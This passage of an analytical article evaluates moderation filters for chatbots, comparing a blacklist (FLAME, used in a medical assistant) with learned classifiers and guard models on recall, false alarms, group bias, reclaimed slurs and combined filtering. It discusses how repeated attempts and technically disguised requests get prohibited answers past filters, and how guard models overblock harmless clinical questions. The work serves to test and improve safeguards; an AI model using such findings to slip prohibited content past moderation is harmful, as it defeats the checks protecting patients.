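Even that ranking could be due to chance. Every percentage in the first two columns of figures matches a whole number of requests out of 159, so the set almost certainly contained 159 requests. On that basis, GigaChat's successes fell from 44 to 6. If they had fallen to 4, the drop would have been 11-fold, the largest of the six.

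For Claude, 75 of 148 successes remained, compared with 13 of 123 for GPT-4o-mini, a difference too large to be chance. The cause isn't necessarily vocabulary. Claude's answers may have been shorter, which would give the list fewer chances to find a match. A better test would be to build a list from each model's answers and try every list on every model. If Bakulin and colleagues are right, each list should do best on the model it was built from.

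CLARITY also runs on GigaChat, so if its moderator is FLAME, the moderator is working with the model most favourable to it. Shaposhnikov and colleagues designed CLARITY to work with any language model, but all their results come from GigaChat. A hospital that switched to another model would have to measure the moderator's recall again.

### Why these success rates don't give recall

FLAME stopped 89% of the requests that would otherwise have succeeded on GPT-4o-mini. This figure is different from recall, which is measured on single messages, because a request in this test succeeds if any one of many attempts does.

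Suppose each attempt produces a prohibited answer with probability q, and the filter flags such answers with recall R. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q(1 − R))ᴺ.

The table shows this for q = 1%, with no filter and with a filter whose recall is 90%.

| Attempts | No filter | Filter with 90% recall | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 9.6-fold |
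| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.7-fold |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6-fold |

The filter is equally good in every row, but it looks much worse after 1,000 attempts than after ten. Calculating recall from the success rates requires q for each request and model, which Bakulin and colleagues don't report.

DeepSeek's result suggests that the attempts are not independent either. Without FLAME, every request to DeepSeek succeeded quickly, so repeated attempts would probably have produced several prohibited answers to each request. If the list had missed a random 9% of these answers, matching its miss rate on FLAME's test set, a request with ten prohibited answers would have had about a 60% chance of getting one through. With FLAME, only 11.3% of the requests succeeded. The list probably caught nearly every answer to most requests and repeatedly missed the answers to a few. That could happen if the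 list had few entries for some subjects.

### The case for lists

Most of the evidence on slang and misspelling comes from messages between people, some of whom chose their words to get past a filter. A chatbot normally has no reason to do that. A patient may ask about "benzos" or misspell propranolol, but the reply will probably use the standard name and spelling. The six-model test also supports checking replies, which works however the user phrased the request. The list cut the success rate by roughly half in the worst case and by about nine tenths in the best.

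This advantage disappears if the reply is in a language the list doesn't cover. It also doesn't help with patients' own messages, which CLARITY's moderator checks too.

Lists are also quick to fix. A developer can add "nosh" in a minute and rebuild FLAME's whole list within hours, so the weekly updates in China's standard are easy to make. *Using GPT-3 to Build a Lexicon of Drugs of Abuse Synonyms* (Carpenter and Altman, 2023) showed that even GPT-3 could suggest slang and common misspellings for drugs.

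Noticing that something is missing from the list is the slow part. A patient whose question the filter wrongly blocks may complain, but someone who gets a soup recipe from a medical assistant has no reason to, so the developers have to look for misses among the messages that passed. If 1% of messages were prohibited and FLAME performed as it did in its test, they would have to read more than 1,000 of the passed messages, on average, to find one miss.

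## Which harmless messages does a list block?

FLAME wrongly flagged about 58 of the 4,222 harmless messages in its test set. Bakulin and colleagues don't describe those messages, but each must have contained a banned phrase. The harmless messages a list blocks therefore depend on who else uses its banned phrases, and how often.

### How much one word proves

A banned word is evidence that a message is about a banned subject. The evidence is strong if harmless messages rarely contain the word and weak if they often do. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

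odds after seeing the word = odds before × (share of prohibited messages with the word / share of harmless messages with the word)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, a general chatbot and a medical one both ban illegal drugs as a topic. In both services, 1% of messages are prohibited, so the odds that a message is prohibited are 1 to 99 before we look at its words, and 40% of prohibited messages contain "drug". But the word appears in only 0.2% of harmless messages in the general chat, compared with 8% in the medical one.

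| | General chat | Medical chat |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of "drug" | 200 | 5 |
| Prohibited messages with "drug", per 10,000 messages | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless messages with "drug", per 10,000 messages | 20 | 792 |
| Chance that a message with "drug" is prohibited | 67% | 5% |

Two-thirds of the messages this entry blocks in one service should be blocked, compared with one in 20 in the other. In the medical chat, this one word would produce a false-positive rate of 8%, about six times that of FLAME's whole list.

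A narrower phrase is usually better evidence that a message is prohibited. If "sell drug" occurs in 5% of prohibited messages and 0.01% of harmless medical ones, its likelihood ratio is 500, and about five of every six messages it flags are prohibited. But it catches only 5 of the 100 prohibited messages, while "drug" catches 40.

Other words in a message can be evidence that it is harmless. Suppose "prescribe" occurs in 15% of harmless medical messages and 1% of prohibited ones. If it occurs independently of the banned word within each class, a message with both has a likelihood ratio of 5 × 1/15, or one third, so it is less likely to be prohibited than a message chosen at random. A blacklist can't use this evidence, because none of its entries count in a message's favour.

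### Double meanings and quotations

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) published an early measurement of how weak such evidence can be. They took a list of words and phrases that internet users had submitted to the website Hatebase as hate speech, and randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets that contained an entry from it. At least three people judged each tweet as hate speech, merely offensive, or neither.

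Of the 24,802 tweets with a majority verdict, only 5% were labelled hate speech, and the judges were unanimous in applying that label to just 1.3%. Another 76% were labelled offensive but not hateful, and 16.6% neither. The list's precision on these tweets was 5% for hate speech but a little over 80% for all offensive language, so it might suit a developer who only wants to keep a chatbot polite. Nobody labelled tweets that didn't match the list, so the study doesn't give its recall or false-positive rate.

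Some of the harmless tweets contained words with two meanings. "Charlie" and "bird" were on the list, although people seldom use either as an insult. Other tweets used listed words approvingly. In one, a gay man was pleased that an openly queer actor had a leading role.

People also repeat offensive words without meaning them. Some tweets quoted rap lyrics, and one asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" name "Redskins". Human judges had marked that tweet as hate speech, and Davidson and colleagues suspect the judges skimmed it and reacted to the word. A list that includes "cocaine" would also flag a medical chatbot's warning not to take cocaine with a heart medicine.

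Davidson and colleagues advise anyone who must use a list to choose a small, precise one over a large one with higher recall, and they published a shorter version of the Hatebase list. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested a refined version by the same team on ordinary web pages. The list's five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white". On web pages, "married to" appears mostly in biographies, though both phrases may have been good signs of abuse in the tweets. The test probably exaggerates the problem, since it covered only sentences that named a person.

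### Medical and educational pages

The photo library Shutterstock keeps a list of obscene and sexual words to filter its search suggestions and recommendations. According to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the test for an entry is "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" Wrongly banning a word does little harm there, because customers can presumably still type a word that isn't suggested.

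Researchers at Google later repurposed this list to filter C4, a huge collection of English web pages for training language models. They dropped every page that contained a word on the list. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what this removed in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

The list removed 8% of the pages, reducing the collection from 395 million to 365 million. But it removed 21% of the text, because the dropped pages averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. A long page is more likely to contain a match even if it is harmless, and so is a long chatbot reply.

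Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the removed pages and had a program sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics. Some of the other 69% of pages may have been removed correctly, since a page about politics can also be full of abuse. But the list included "sex", so it would also have removed a page on contraception or on the sex of a fetus.

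The list also removed more pages in some dialects than in others. It removed 42% of the pages that a separate program classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as white-aligned English. The program was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified some slangy or explicit pages, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

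Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to build training collections. Their results are weaker evidence against using a list for a single chatbot, because its developers can use their own users' messages to prune the list, as FLAME's developers did.

### Words that name groups of people

Words for sexual orientation were among the most likely to appear on pages that the C4 filter removed. In a small sample of these pages, Dodge and colleagues judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including some about same-sex marriage and dating. Most of the removals in the sample were therefore arguably correct.

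*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares word lists with newer filters on sentences from 102,727 English web pages. The lists are Shutterstock's and the refined Hatebase list, and the newer systems are two learned filters, Dolma's and HateBERT, and three guard models. The table gives the share of sentences each system flagged among those mentioning transgender people and those mentioning cisgender (not transgender) people. It counts Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as a flag.

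| System | Type | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase | word list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma | learned filter | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | learned filter | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | guard model | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | guard model | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | guard model | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The Shutterstock list and all three guard models flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often. The Hatebase list flagged them less often, because its slurs are mostly aimed at other groups.

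These rates are far higher than on ordinary text, and they are not false-positive rates. Stranisci and colleagues write that they calculated them on sentences that at least one of the first four systems had flagged. That can't be quite right, because the four rates in each column would then add up to at least 100%. The cisgender rates add up to only 77.3%, so at least 22.7% of those sentences must have passed all four filters. Perhaps the researchers used a looser threshold to select the sentences than to calculate the rates. Either way, flagged sentences make up a far larger share of the sample than of the web. On unselected pages, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the Shutterstock list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions of named people, depending on the group.

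Counting only flagged sentences can also create a gap between groups that the list treats alike. Suppose a list flags 2% of all sentences about each of two groups, while other filters flag a further 2% for the first group and 0.6% for the second. The list then accounts for 50% of the first group's flagged sentences and 77% of the second's. The true gap between transgender and cisgender mentions could therefore be smaller or larger than the one in the table.

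The evidence is better for a gap between women and men. In the 2026 audit, the Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. On the unselected pages, it removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. But some of these sentences were sexual. Among the mentions of Western women that the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor.

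The audit's most extreme result is for Central America. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning people or places from the region, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Rates this close to 100% suggest that many of the sentences came from a few similar pages, such as adult sites. If so, the rates are weak evidence of how the systems treat Central Americans in general.

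### Do the other systems and human readers agree?

Two filters that flag few messages will agree on most of them by chance, since both let nearly everything through. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The audit's two human annotators gave the same verdict on 85% of the sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46. Both would have kept most of the sentences, so they would have agreed on about 72% by chance.

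The Shutterstock list, which consists of sexual words, agreed with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard more closely than Llama Guard did. The list's kappa was 0.50 with each of those two models, while Llama Guard's was 0.34 with one and 0.30 with the other. The list's kappa with Llama Guard was 0.25.

Stranisci and colleagues see this as a sign that guard models depend on the same words as the list. That may be partly true, but two systems that both recognise real sexual content would also agree. Kappa measures agreement and can't show which system, if either, is right.

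The researchers gave the two annotators, both undergraduate linguistics students, 500 sentences and asked whether they would remove each one. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. These percentages don't show how often flags are wrong in general, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Such sentences are more likely to be borderline than those that every system flags.

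The annotators also judged web text that might be used to train a model, rather than a chatbot's replies. They wanted to keep 54 sentences for expressing political views and 22 for making sex workers visible, including an advert for "call girls in Hyderabad". A medical assistant that bans politics should block many of the political sentences, and few hospitals would want their chatbot to produce the ones about sex workers. So when a topic ban blocks a sentence that an annotator would keep, it isn't always a false alarm.

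One of the audit's examples describes how doctors scrape a wart to look for tiny blood clots. Both word lists let it through, but Dolma's learned filter flagged it and Qwen3Guard marked it as controversial. Learned systems can block clinical text that a list would pass. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), guard models blocked between 0.2% and 7.4% of harmless clinical questions.

Pruning a list on harmless messages protects most patients from false alarms, but it is less effective for small groups. Suppose one patient in 200 is transgender, these patients write as many messages as anyone else, and a banned word appears in 1 in 100 of their harmless messages and in nobody else's. The word then occurs in 1 in 20,000 harmless messages overall, so it has a 37% chance of surviving FLAME's pruning. If it survives, it blocks 1% of these patients' harmless messages but adds so little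 to the overall false-positive rate that a developer who checks only that rate would not notice.

### Reclaimed slurs

Members of an insulted group sometimes use a slur among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship, which linguists call reclaiming it. A word list can't distinguish this from an attack, because the word is the same. A language model might do better, since it reads the rest of the message.

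In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested this on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs (one racist, one homophobic and one misogynist). At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and for about 59% of the posts, the majority considered the slur reclaimed. Chance and Chang compared these judgements with those of four general language models, four moderation models and Perspective, an older commercial classifier.

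Agreement (kappa) between the systems and the community ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the racist slur, nearly every system scored below zero, which means it agreed with the community less often than chance. The moderation model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly all the hostile ones as harmful, much as a blacklist with three entries would have done.

Adding definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the instructions helped some models and made others worse. The F1 score of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because the model became more lenient. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, rather as deleting a word from a blacklist makes it more lenient towards both kinds of post.

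Most of these models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to them, because the annotators were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the basic instructions to the models apparently didn't mention this. The meaning of a post often depends on who wrote it, and even a very capable system may not be able to tell that from the text.

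For chatbots, the problem mostly affects users' messages. A chatbot doesn't belong to any of these groups, so its developers lose little by keeping it from using slurs as terms of friendship. It may still need to quote a slur, for example to explain what an insult means.

### When is blocking too much acceptable?

A developer can reasonably reply that some false alarms don't matter. Shutterstock's list blocks many innocent words, but customers lose only a suggestion. Likewise, someone who wants a soup recipe from a narrow service such as a medical assistant can find one elsewhere in seconds, so the assistant's developers can ban cooking words quite freely, as long as patients rarely need them. If a patient does use one, CLARITY prompts her to rephrase, and often she can.

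This defence works when the person can easily get the answer another way and a delay does little harm. Both conditions can fail in a medical service. Suppose a list bans "overdose" and "lethal dose" to keep the chatbot from helping with suicide. A father whose child has just swallowed some tablets may write "How many of these are an overdose?" If the chatbot replies that it didn't understand and asks him to rephrase, he could lose critical minutes. A person thinking of suicide who gets the same reply may stop seeking help.

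Shaposhnikov and colleagues estimate that about 7% of CLARITY's dialogues are genuinely critical. When the emergency detector flags a critical case, CLARITY tells the patient to call 103, the Russian ambulance number, immediately. But the detector misses about half of the emergencies, and the CLARITY paper doesn't specify whether it runs before or after the moderator. If the moderator runs first and stops the message, the detector might never receive it, which would leave the standard questionnaire about warning signs as the patient's main protection.

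A developer can reduce the risk of blocking harmless messages by requiring more evidence than one word. *Aletheia* (2026) describes an assistant for clinicians that refuses questions about lethal doses and most other questions about dosing. Its filter blocks a message only if it contains both a sign of danger and a sign that the writer is asking for something. If the filter required only a sign of danger, it would block ordinary notes about drugs a patient has already received.

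The filter made no mistakes on 21 test messages, but only 12 of them were supposed to pass. A filter that wrongly blocks 20% of such messages would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 12. The rule also wouldn't help the father, because his message contains both signs.

For the father, the order of the checks and the wording of the refusal matter more. A service can run its emergency detector before the blacklist, so that a topic ban never hides an urgent message. With a nested list, it can also respond to a match under "suicide" with phone numbers for an ambulance and a crisis line instead of asking the user to rephrase. That reply still wouldn't answer the father's question about the tablets, but it would tell him whom to call.

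## Do learned classifiers do better, and does it help to combine them with a list?

A learned classifier can use evidence that a blacklist ignores, such as "prescribe" next to "drug", because its output depends on the whole message. Classifiers trained to detect a particular kind of harm can do it well, but several popular ones fail almost completely in other subjects. The main tests of guard models in specialised fields don't include a topic blacklist, so they can't show whether a guard model or a blacklist would do better in a medical assistant. Combining a classifier with a blacklist can help a lot, but only if they tend to make different mistakes.

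### Scores and thresholds

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three classifiers to detect toxic text. Each one uses an existing language model to turn the text into a long row of numbers, x₁ to x_d. It then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

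Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Contributions to the sum can be negative, so some features of a message can lower its score. The filter flags the message if the score is above a threshold, which the developer can change without retraining.

The test used 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about groups of people. The counts in the table follow from the published precision and recall.

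| Underlying model | Threshold | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 93% | 0.90 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 63% | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 77% | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 55% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 97% | 0.99 |

For BERT, an older and much smaller model than Llama, a threshold of 0.48 gives the largest gap between recall and the false-positive rate. Lowering it to 0.13 catches the last 14 toxic texts but adds 53 false alarms. Both rows describe the same classifier, so an F1 score reported without its threshold is little help in predicting how a classifier will behave in someone else's service.

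The perfect recall at 0.13 is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose that threshold to catch those 100 texts. In a larger set of 10,000 toxic texts, all three classifiers gave some texts scores between 0.002 and 0.07, below every threshold in the table.

A poorly chosen threshold can make a useful classifier look worthless. In *ExpGuard*'s tests, Google's guard model ShieldGemma flagged only 1% of harmful finance prompts at its usual threshold. At a threshold where it flagged 5% of the harmless prompts, it caught 62% of the harmful ones.

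Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that filters can't let less harm through without blocking more harmless content, making the answers less useful or slowing the service down. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells such filters. A developer who only moves a threshold does have to trade missed harm against false alarms. But the Llama classifier caught more toxic texts than the BERT one and raised fewer false alarms, so a better model can reduce both errors, though the check is slower and more expensive.

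### A list and a classifier for the same documents

*Deep Ignorance* describes a list and a learned classifier that both identify documents that could help someone make biological weapons, so that these can be removed from a language model's training data. To build the list, the researchers had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out scientific terms from 15,231 relevant papers and then check each term again. After further selection, 6,178 terms remained, including "coronaviruses", "viral evolution" and "bioinformatics". The list flags a document that contains at least two of these terms, so it requires more evidence than FLAME's list does.

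The researchers tested the list on two sets of documents. The first contains papers and versions of them that a language model rewrote as lectures, exams or articles. The second adds web pages that Llama 3.3 70B labelled. The last column isn't in the paper but can be calculated from the other three.

| Test set | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewritten papers | 98.0% | 58.3% | 68.8% | 54% |
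| The same, plus web pages | 98.2% | 44.0% | 54.7% | 69% |

To calculate it, let π be the share of documents that the list should flag, R the recall, P the precision and A the accuracy, which is the share of all decisions that are correct. The misses make up π(1 − R) of all documents and the false alarms πR(1/P − 1). Together they must equal the share of wrong decisions, 1 − A, which gives

π = (1 − A) / (1 + R/P − 2R).

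For the papers, π is 0.433, so false alarms make up 30.4% of all documents. Dividing by the harmless share, 56.7%, gives a false-alarm rate of 54%. With the web pages, π is 0.357, false alarms make up 44.6% of all documents, and the rate is 69%. The document counts by type in the appendix imply almost the same values of π, 0.432 and 0.356.

The harmless documents, more than half of which were flagged, are unusual. Many of those in the first set are papers on general biology, which share vocabulary with papers on dangerous biology. Testing FLAME's ban on illegal drugs only on conversations between pharmacists would create a similar problem.

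The 69% is even less informative. The researchers took the extra web pages from those the list had already flagged, so the list's false-positive rate on the harmless ones had to be 100%. Adding 6,637 harmless pages did raise the number of false alarms from about 6,900 to about 13,500, so the list must have flagged practically all of them.

The same appendix allows a better estimate of the list's false-positive rate on ordinary web pages. Llama labelled about 75,000 pages that the list had flagged and classified only 8,538 of them, or 11%, as containing the unwanted knowledge. The list flags 8.4% of all documents in the main training data, so if the labelled pages were typical, it wrongly flags about 7.5% of harmless web pages. That would make its false-positive rate about seven times as high on the papers as on the web.

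The learned classifier is a version of ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The appendix gives its threshold, 0.0105, but not its precision or recall, so readers can't compare its accuracy with the list's. The paper does report the results of using the two together, described below.

### Finance, medicine and law

*ExpGuard*'s guard model specialises in finance, medicine and law. It has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. One harmful prompt it should catch is a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in valuing assets. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, and concealing it could mislead investors. A blacklist could hardly ban "haircut", because the word also has legitimate uses in banking and everyday speech.

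The table shows recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is close to FLAME's. WildGuard is an older, general-purpose guard model.

| Model and type of message | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard, prompts | 86.5% | 83.7% | 88.5% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 66.8% | 59.3% | 74.9% |
| ExpGuard, replies | 83.3% | 42.7% | 66.7% |
| WildGuard, replies | 73.6% | 47.7% | 71.2% |

The results for replies matter more for output moderation, and they are worse. At this setting, the specialist model misses more than half of the harmful medical replies. Allowing a false-positive rate of 5% raises its recall on these replies to 74.9%.

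The figures for medical replies are quite uncertain, though. The published percentages are consistent with a test on 187 harmless medical replies, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows only one. The second-highest score among those replies therefore determines the threshold, and one odd reply could change the recall considerably.

ExpGuard also had an advantage over its rivals because its developers made its specialised training data and the test the same way. GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts around technical terms, other models wrote the replies, and a panel of three language models supplied the labels. People with banking experience checked the labels in finance, but nobody with comparable expertise checked those in medicine or law. When the developers trained ExpGuard without the specialised examples, its F1 score for prompts fell from 0.93 to 0.85, but its score for replies barely changed.

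The general moderation services did far worse. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective and Detoxify all had F1 scores below 0.01 on this test, for both prompts and replies. They mainly detect content such as hate and sexual material, which a politely worded request to mislead investors doesn't contain. A crude list of suspicious financial phrases might have scored higher.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* tests guard models on 1,100 harmful medical queries about subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal overdoses, and on 1,000 harmless questions from a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. It gives two different sets of results for the harmless questions.

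| Filter | Harmful queries blocked | Harmless blocked, main text | Harmless blocked, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 98.6% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B) | 97.5% | 3.8% | not given |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 98.5% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 46.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The discrepancy matters most for ShieldGemma. A rate of 1.3% would be about the same as FLAME's, while 5.3% would be nearly four times as high. ShieldGemma's 98.5% is doubtful too, since the paper also reports that the model blocked 1,044 of the 1,100 harmful queries, or 94.9%. In both versions, though, Llama Guard blocks the most harmless questions and OpenAI's endpoint the fewest.

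Exam questions are a convenient source of harmless text, but they use formal clinical language. Patients write less formally, so a guard model might block more or fewer of their questions. The test also covers only queries, not replies.

### Why these results can't be compared with FLAME's

Llama Guard's results vary from one test to another by much more than the gap between its 98.6% and FLAME's recall of 90.9%, so those two figures don't show that the guard model is better. On *ExpGuard*'s medical prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 caught only 60% of the harmful prompts and flagged 16% of the harmless ones. The 1-billion-parameter version did better on both counts in the other medical test. The smaller model is unlikely to be better, so the difference probably comes from the questions. A request for an undetectable poison is easier to recognise than a harmful request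 hidden in technical terms.

FLAME's test also differs from both of these in language, and its list bans subjects as well as harm. A guard model that checks for harm would let a soup recipe through, which is correct under its own rules, but FLAME's test would count it as a miss. Conversely, there is no reason for FLAME's list to ban "haircut".

CLARITY's emergency detector shows that a poor F1 score need not mean a poor method. It is a learned classifier from largely the same team, and it uses much more information than a blacklist does, including a language model's assessment of the case. According to Shaposhnikov and colleagues, the program reduces this information to 423 numbers, and a large set of decision trees uses them to compute the detector's score. The detector was trained on 2,114 dialogues and tested on 682 chats, each of which three physicians labelled independently.

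The detector's F1 score of 0.59 is far below the moderator's 0.95, but the scores come from different tasks, so they don't show that word lists work better than classifiers. Someone who wants help with Python will normally mention Python, but a patient with a heart attack may describe it in the same words as a patient with heartburn. The detector's threshold of 0.11 also favours few false alarms over high recall. The published rates suggest that its test contained only about 65 emergencies, so its recall of 49% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

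A fair comparison would run a list and several guard models on the same chatbot replies, with labels based on the same definition of what is prohibited. Bakulin and colleagues don't report results for any guard model on their 9,178 test messages. Stranisci and colleagues' audit of web pages ran lists and guard models on the same sentences, but mostly measured how far they agreed.

### Cost, explanations and changes

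A list needs far fewer computing resources. FLAME needs 100 megabytes of memory, while a guard model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and usually runs on a graphics processor. Kuamr and colleagues write that checks by a general language model typically take 5 to 10 times as long as checks by a smaller classifier. A patient might not notice an extra half-second, but using a second large model to read every message would add noticeably to the hospital's costs.

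A matched phrase also shows a patient or a developer why text was blocked, which a score of 0.83 doesn't. A language model can write a reason for its verdict, which is useful, but that reason isn't necessarily what produced the verdict.

A list is guaranteed to flag every message that contains one of its phrases. Kezins and colleagues looked for a comparable guarantee for their classifiers. They took the numbers that represent 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, using the minimum and maximum along each direction. They then calculated the lowest score any point in the box could get, by taking the end of each range that lowers the score most. If that score were above the threshold, the classifier would flag everything in the box.

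All three classifiers failed this test at every threshold, including with several smaller boxes. A box can contain points that no real text would produce, so failing the test doesn't prove a practical weakness. But some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes also scored below the thresholds, so the classifiers did miss real toxic text. The method can't turn a failing point back into words, so a developer can't use it to find out which other texts would get through.

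Lists are usually easier to change as well. Adding a phrase takes a minute and can't unblock anything. Changing what a classifier recognises normally means collecting examples and retraining it, which can alter its decisions on unrelated messages, so the developer has to repeat the whole test. *ExpGuard* reports that its model caught more jailbreak attacks in the three specialised fields after being retrained with 270 added examples of such prompts.

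Guard models that follow written rules are in between. A developer can forbid a new subject by adding a sentence, without listing every word people might use for it. One rule can also ban everything except medicine, which could solve the problem of the question about the car that won't start. The developer still has to test the rule, since a model may interpret it more broadly or narrowly than intended.

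### Either filter, or both

A service with both a list and a guard model can block a message if either flags it, or only if both do. Let R₁ and R₂ be their recalls and f₁ and f₂ their false-positive rates. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, so that knowing whether the list is wrong about a message doesn't help predict whether the guard model is.

If either filter may block, a prohibited message gets through only when both miss it, and a harmless one gets through only when both pass it:

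recall = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)

false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

If both must agree, the rates simply multiply:

recall = R₁R₂

false-positive rate = f₁f₂

The table combines FLAME's measured rates with those of an invented guard model with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. The last column applies if 1% of messages are prohibited.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
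|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 90.9% | 1.38% | 40% |
| Guard model alone | 80.0% | 2.00% | 29% |
| Either may block | 98.2% | 3.35% | 23% |
| Both must agree | 72.7% | 0.03% | 96% |

Blocking a message when either filter flags it cuts the misses by four-fifths but more than doubles the list's false alarms. Blocking only when both flag it almost eliminates false alarms but misses more than a quarter of the prohibited messages. That would be a good tradeoff for off-topic requests such as recipes but not for instructions on making a bomb, so a service with a nested list could use a different rule for each subject.

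### When both filters make the same mistakes

The 96% figure is unrealistically high because some messages are hard for any filter. For example, a nurse who asks what dose of morphine would stop a patient's breathing, so that she can avoid giving it, may well trigger both a word list and a guard model.

A correlation coefficient ρ between the two filters' decisions on harmless messages changes the false-positive rate under the agreement rule to

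f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)).

With a moderate correlation of 0.3, the rate in the example is 0.52% instead of 0.03%, nearly 19 times as high. The same correlation on prohibited messages raises recall slightly, from 72.7% to 76.2%. Precision falls from 96% to 60%, which is still better than the list's 40%, but by a much smaller margin. If either filter can block a message on its own, the correlation lowers recall from 98.2% to 94.7%, so the second filter catches only about two-fifths of the prohibited messages the list misses.

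*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* provides some evidence of this effect, although it doesn't involve a list. The researchers put OpenAI's moderation endpoint in front of several language models and had another model judge whether the answers to the 1,100 harmful queries were unsafe. The endpoint blocks 46% of these queries. If its blocks were unrelated to which queries a model answers unsafely, 54% of the unsafe answers would remain. The table compares that expectation with the result.

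| Language model | Unsafe answers without the endpoint | Expected with it | Measured with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Med-V1 3B | 11.0% | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 11.2% | 18.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.9% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 61.8% | 33.4% | 34.0% |

Blocking nearly half of the harmful queries barely reduced Qwen's unsafe answers. The percentages imply that Qwen would have answered only about 24 of the 506 blocked queries (5%) unsafely, compared with about a third of the queries that got through. The endpoint presumably blocks blatant requests, which Qwen mostly refuses anyway, and both fail on the better disguised ones. The endpoint helps Mistral and OpenBioLLM much more because they answer many of the blatant requests too.

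A second filter is therefore more useful if it catches what the first one misses, even if it isn't the most accurate one overall. This is a reason to combine a list with a guard model, because they work so differently. But both might miss harmful messages in plain words, which lack the vocabulary that a list needs and that some guard models also seem to rely on.

A second filter can also replace a good refusal with a worse one. In the same study, Llama 3.1 scored 96.2 out of 100 for "safe helpfulness", a measure of how well answers leave out dangerous details while still offering useful guidance. With Llama Guard in front of it, the score fell to 1.3, because the guard model blocked nearly all the queries before Llama could answer them and the user got a standard refusal instead. Unsafe answers fell only from 1.6% to 0.1%, which was too small a gain to justify the loss of helpfulness for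 this model.

### A list as the first stage

The agreement rule doesn't require both filters to read every message. A list can check everything first and pass only the flagged messages to a guard model, which makes the final decision. The total recall is then

R₁ × s,

where s is the share of the prohibited messages flagged by the list that the guard model also flags. Since s can't be more than 1, the total can't exceed the list's own recall. With FLAME as the first stage, even a perfect guard model would leave 9.1% of prohibited messages undetected, because it would never see them.

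This arrangement saves a lot of computation. If 1% of messages are prohibited, FLAME flags about 2.3% of all messages, and only those need the second check. A guard model that takes half a second would add about 11 milliseconds to the average message. If either filter may block a message, the guard model has to check the 97.7% that the list lets through, so the list saves almost no computation.

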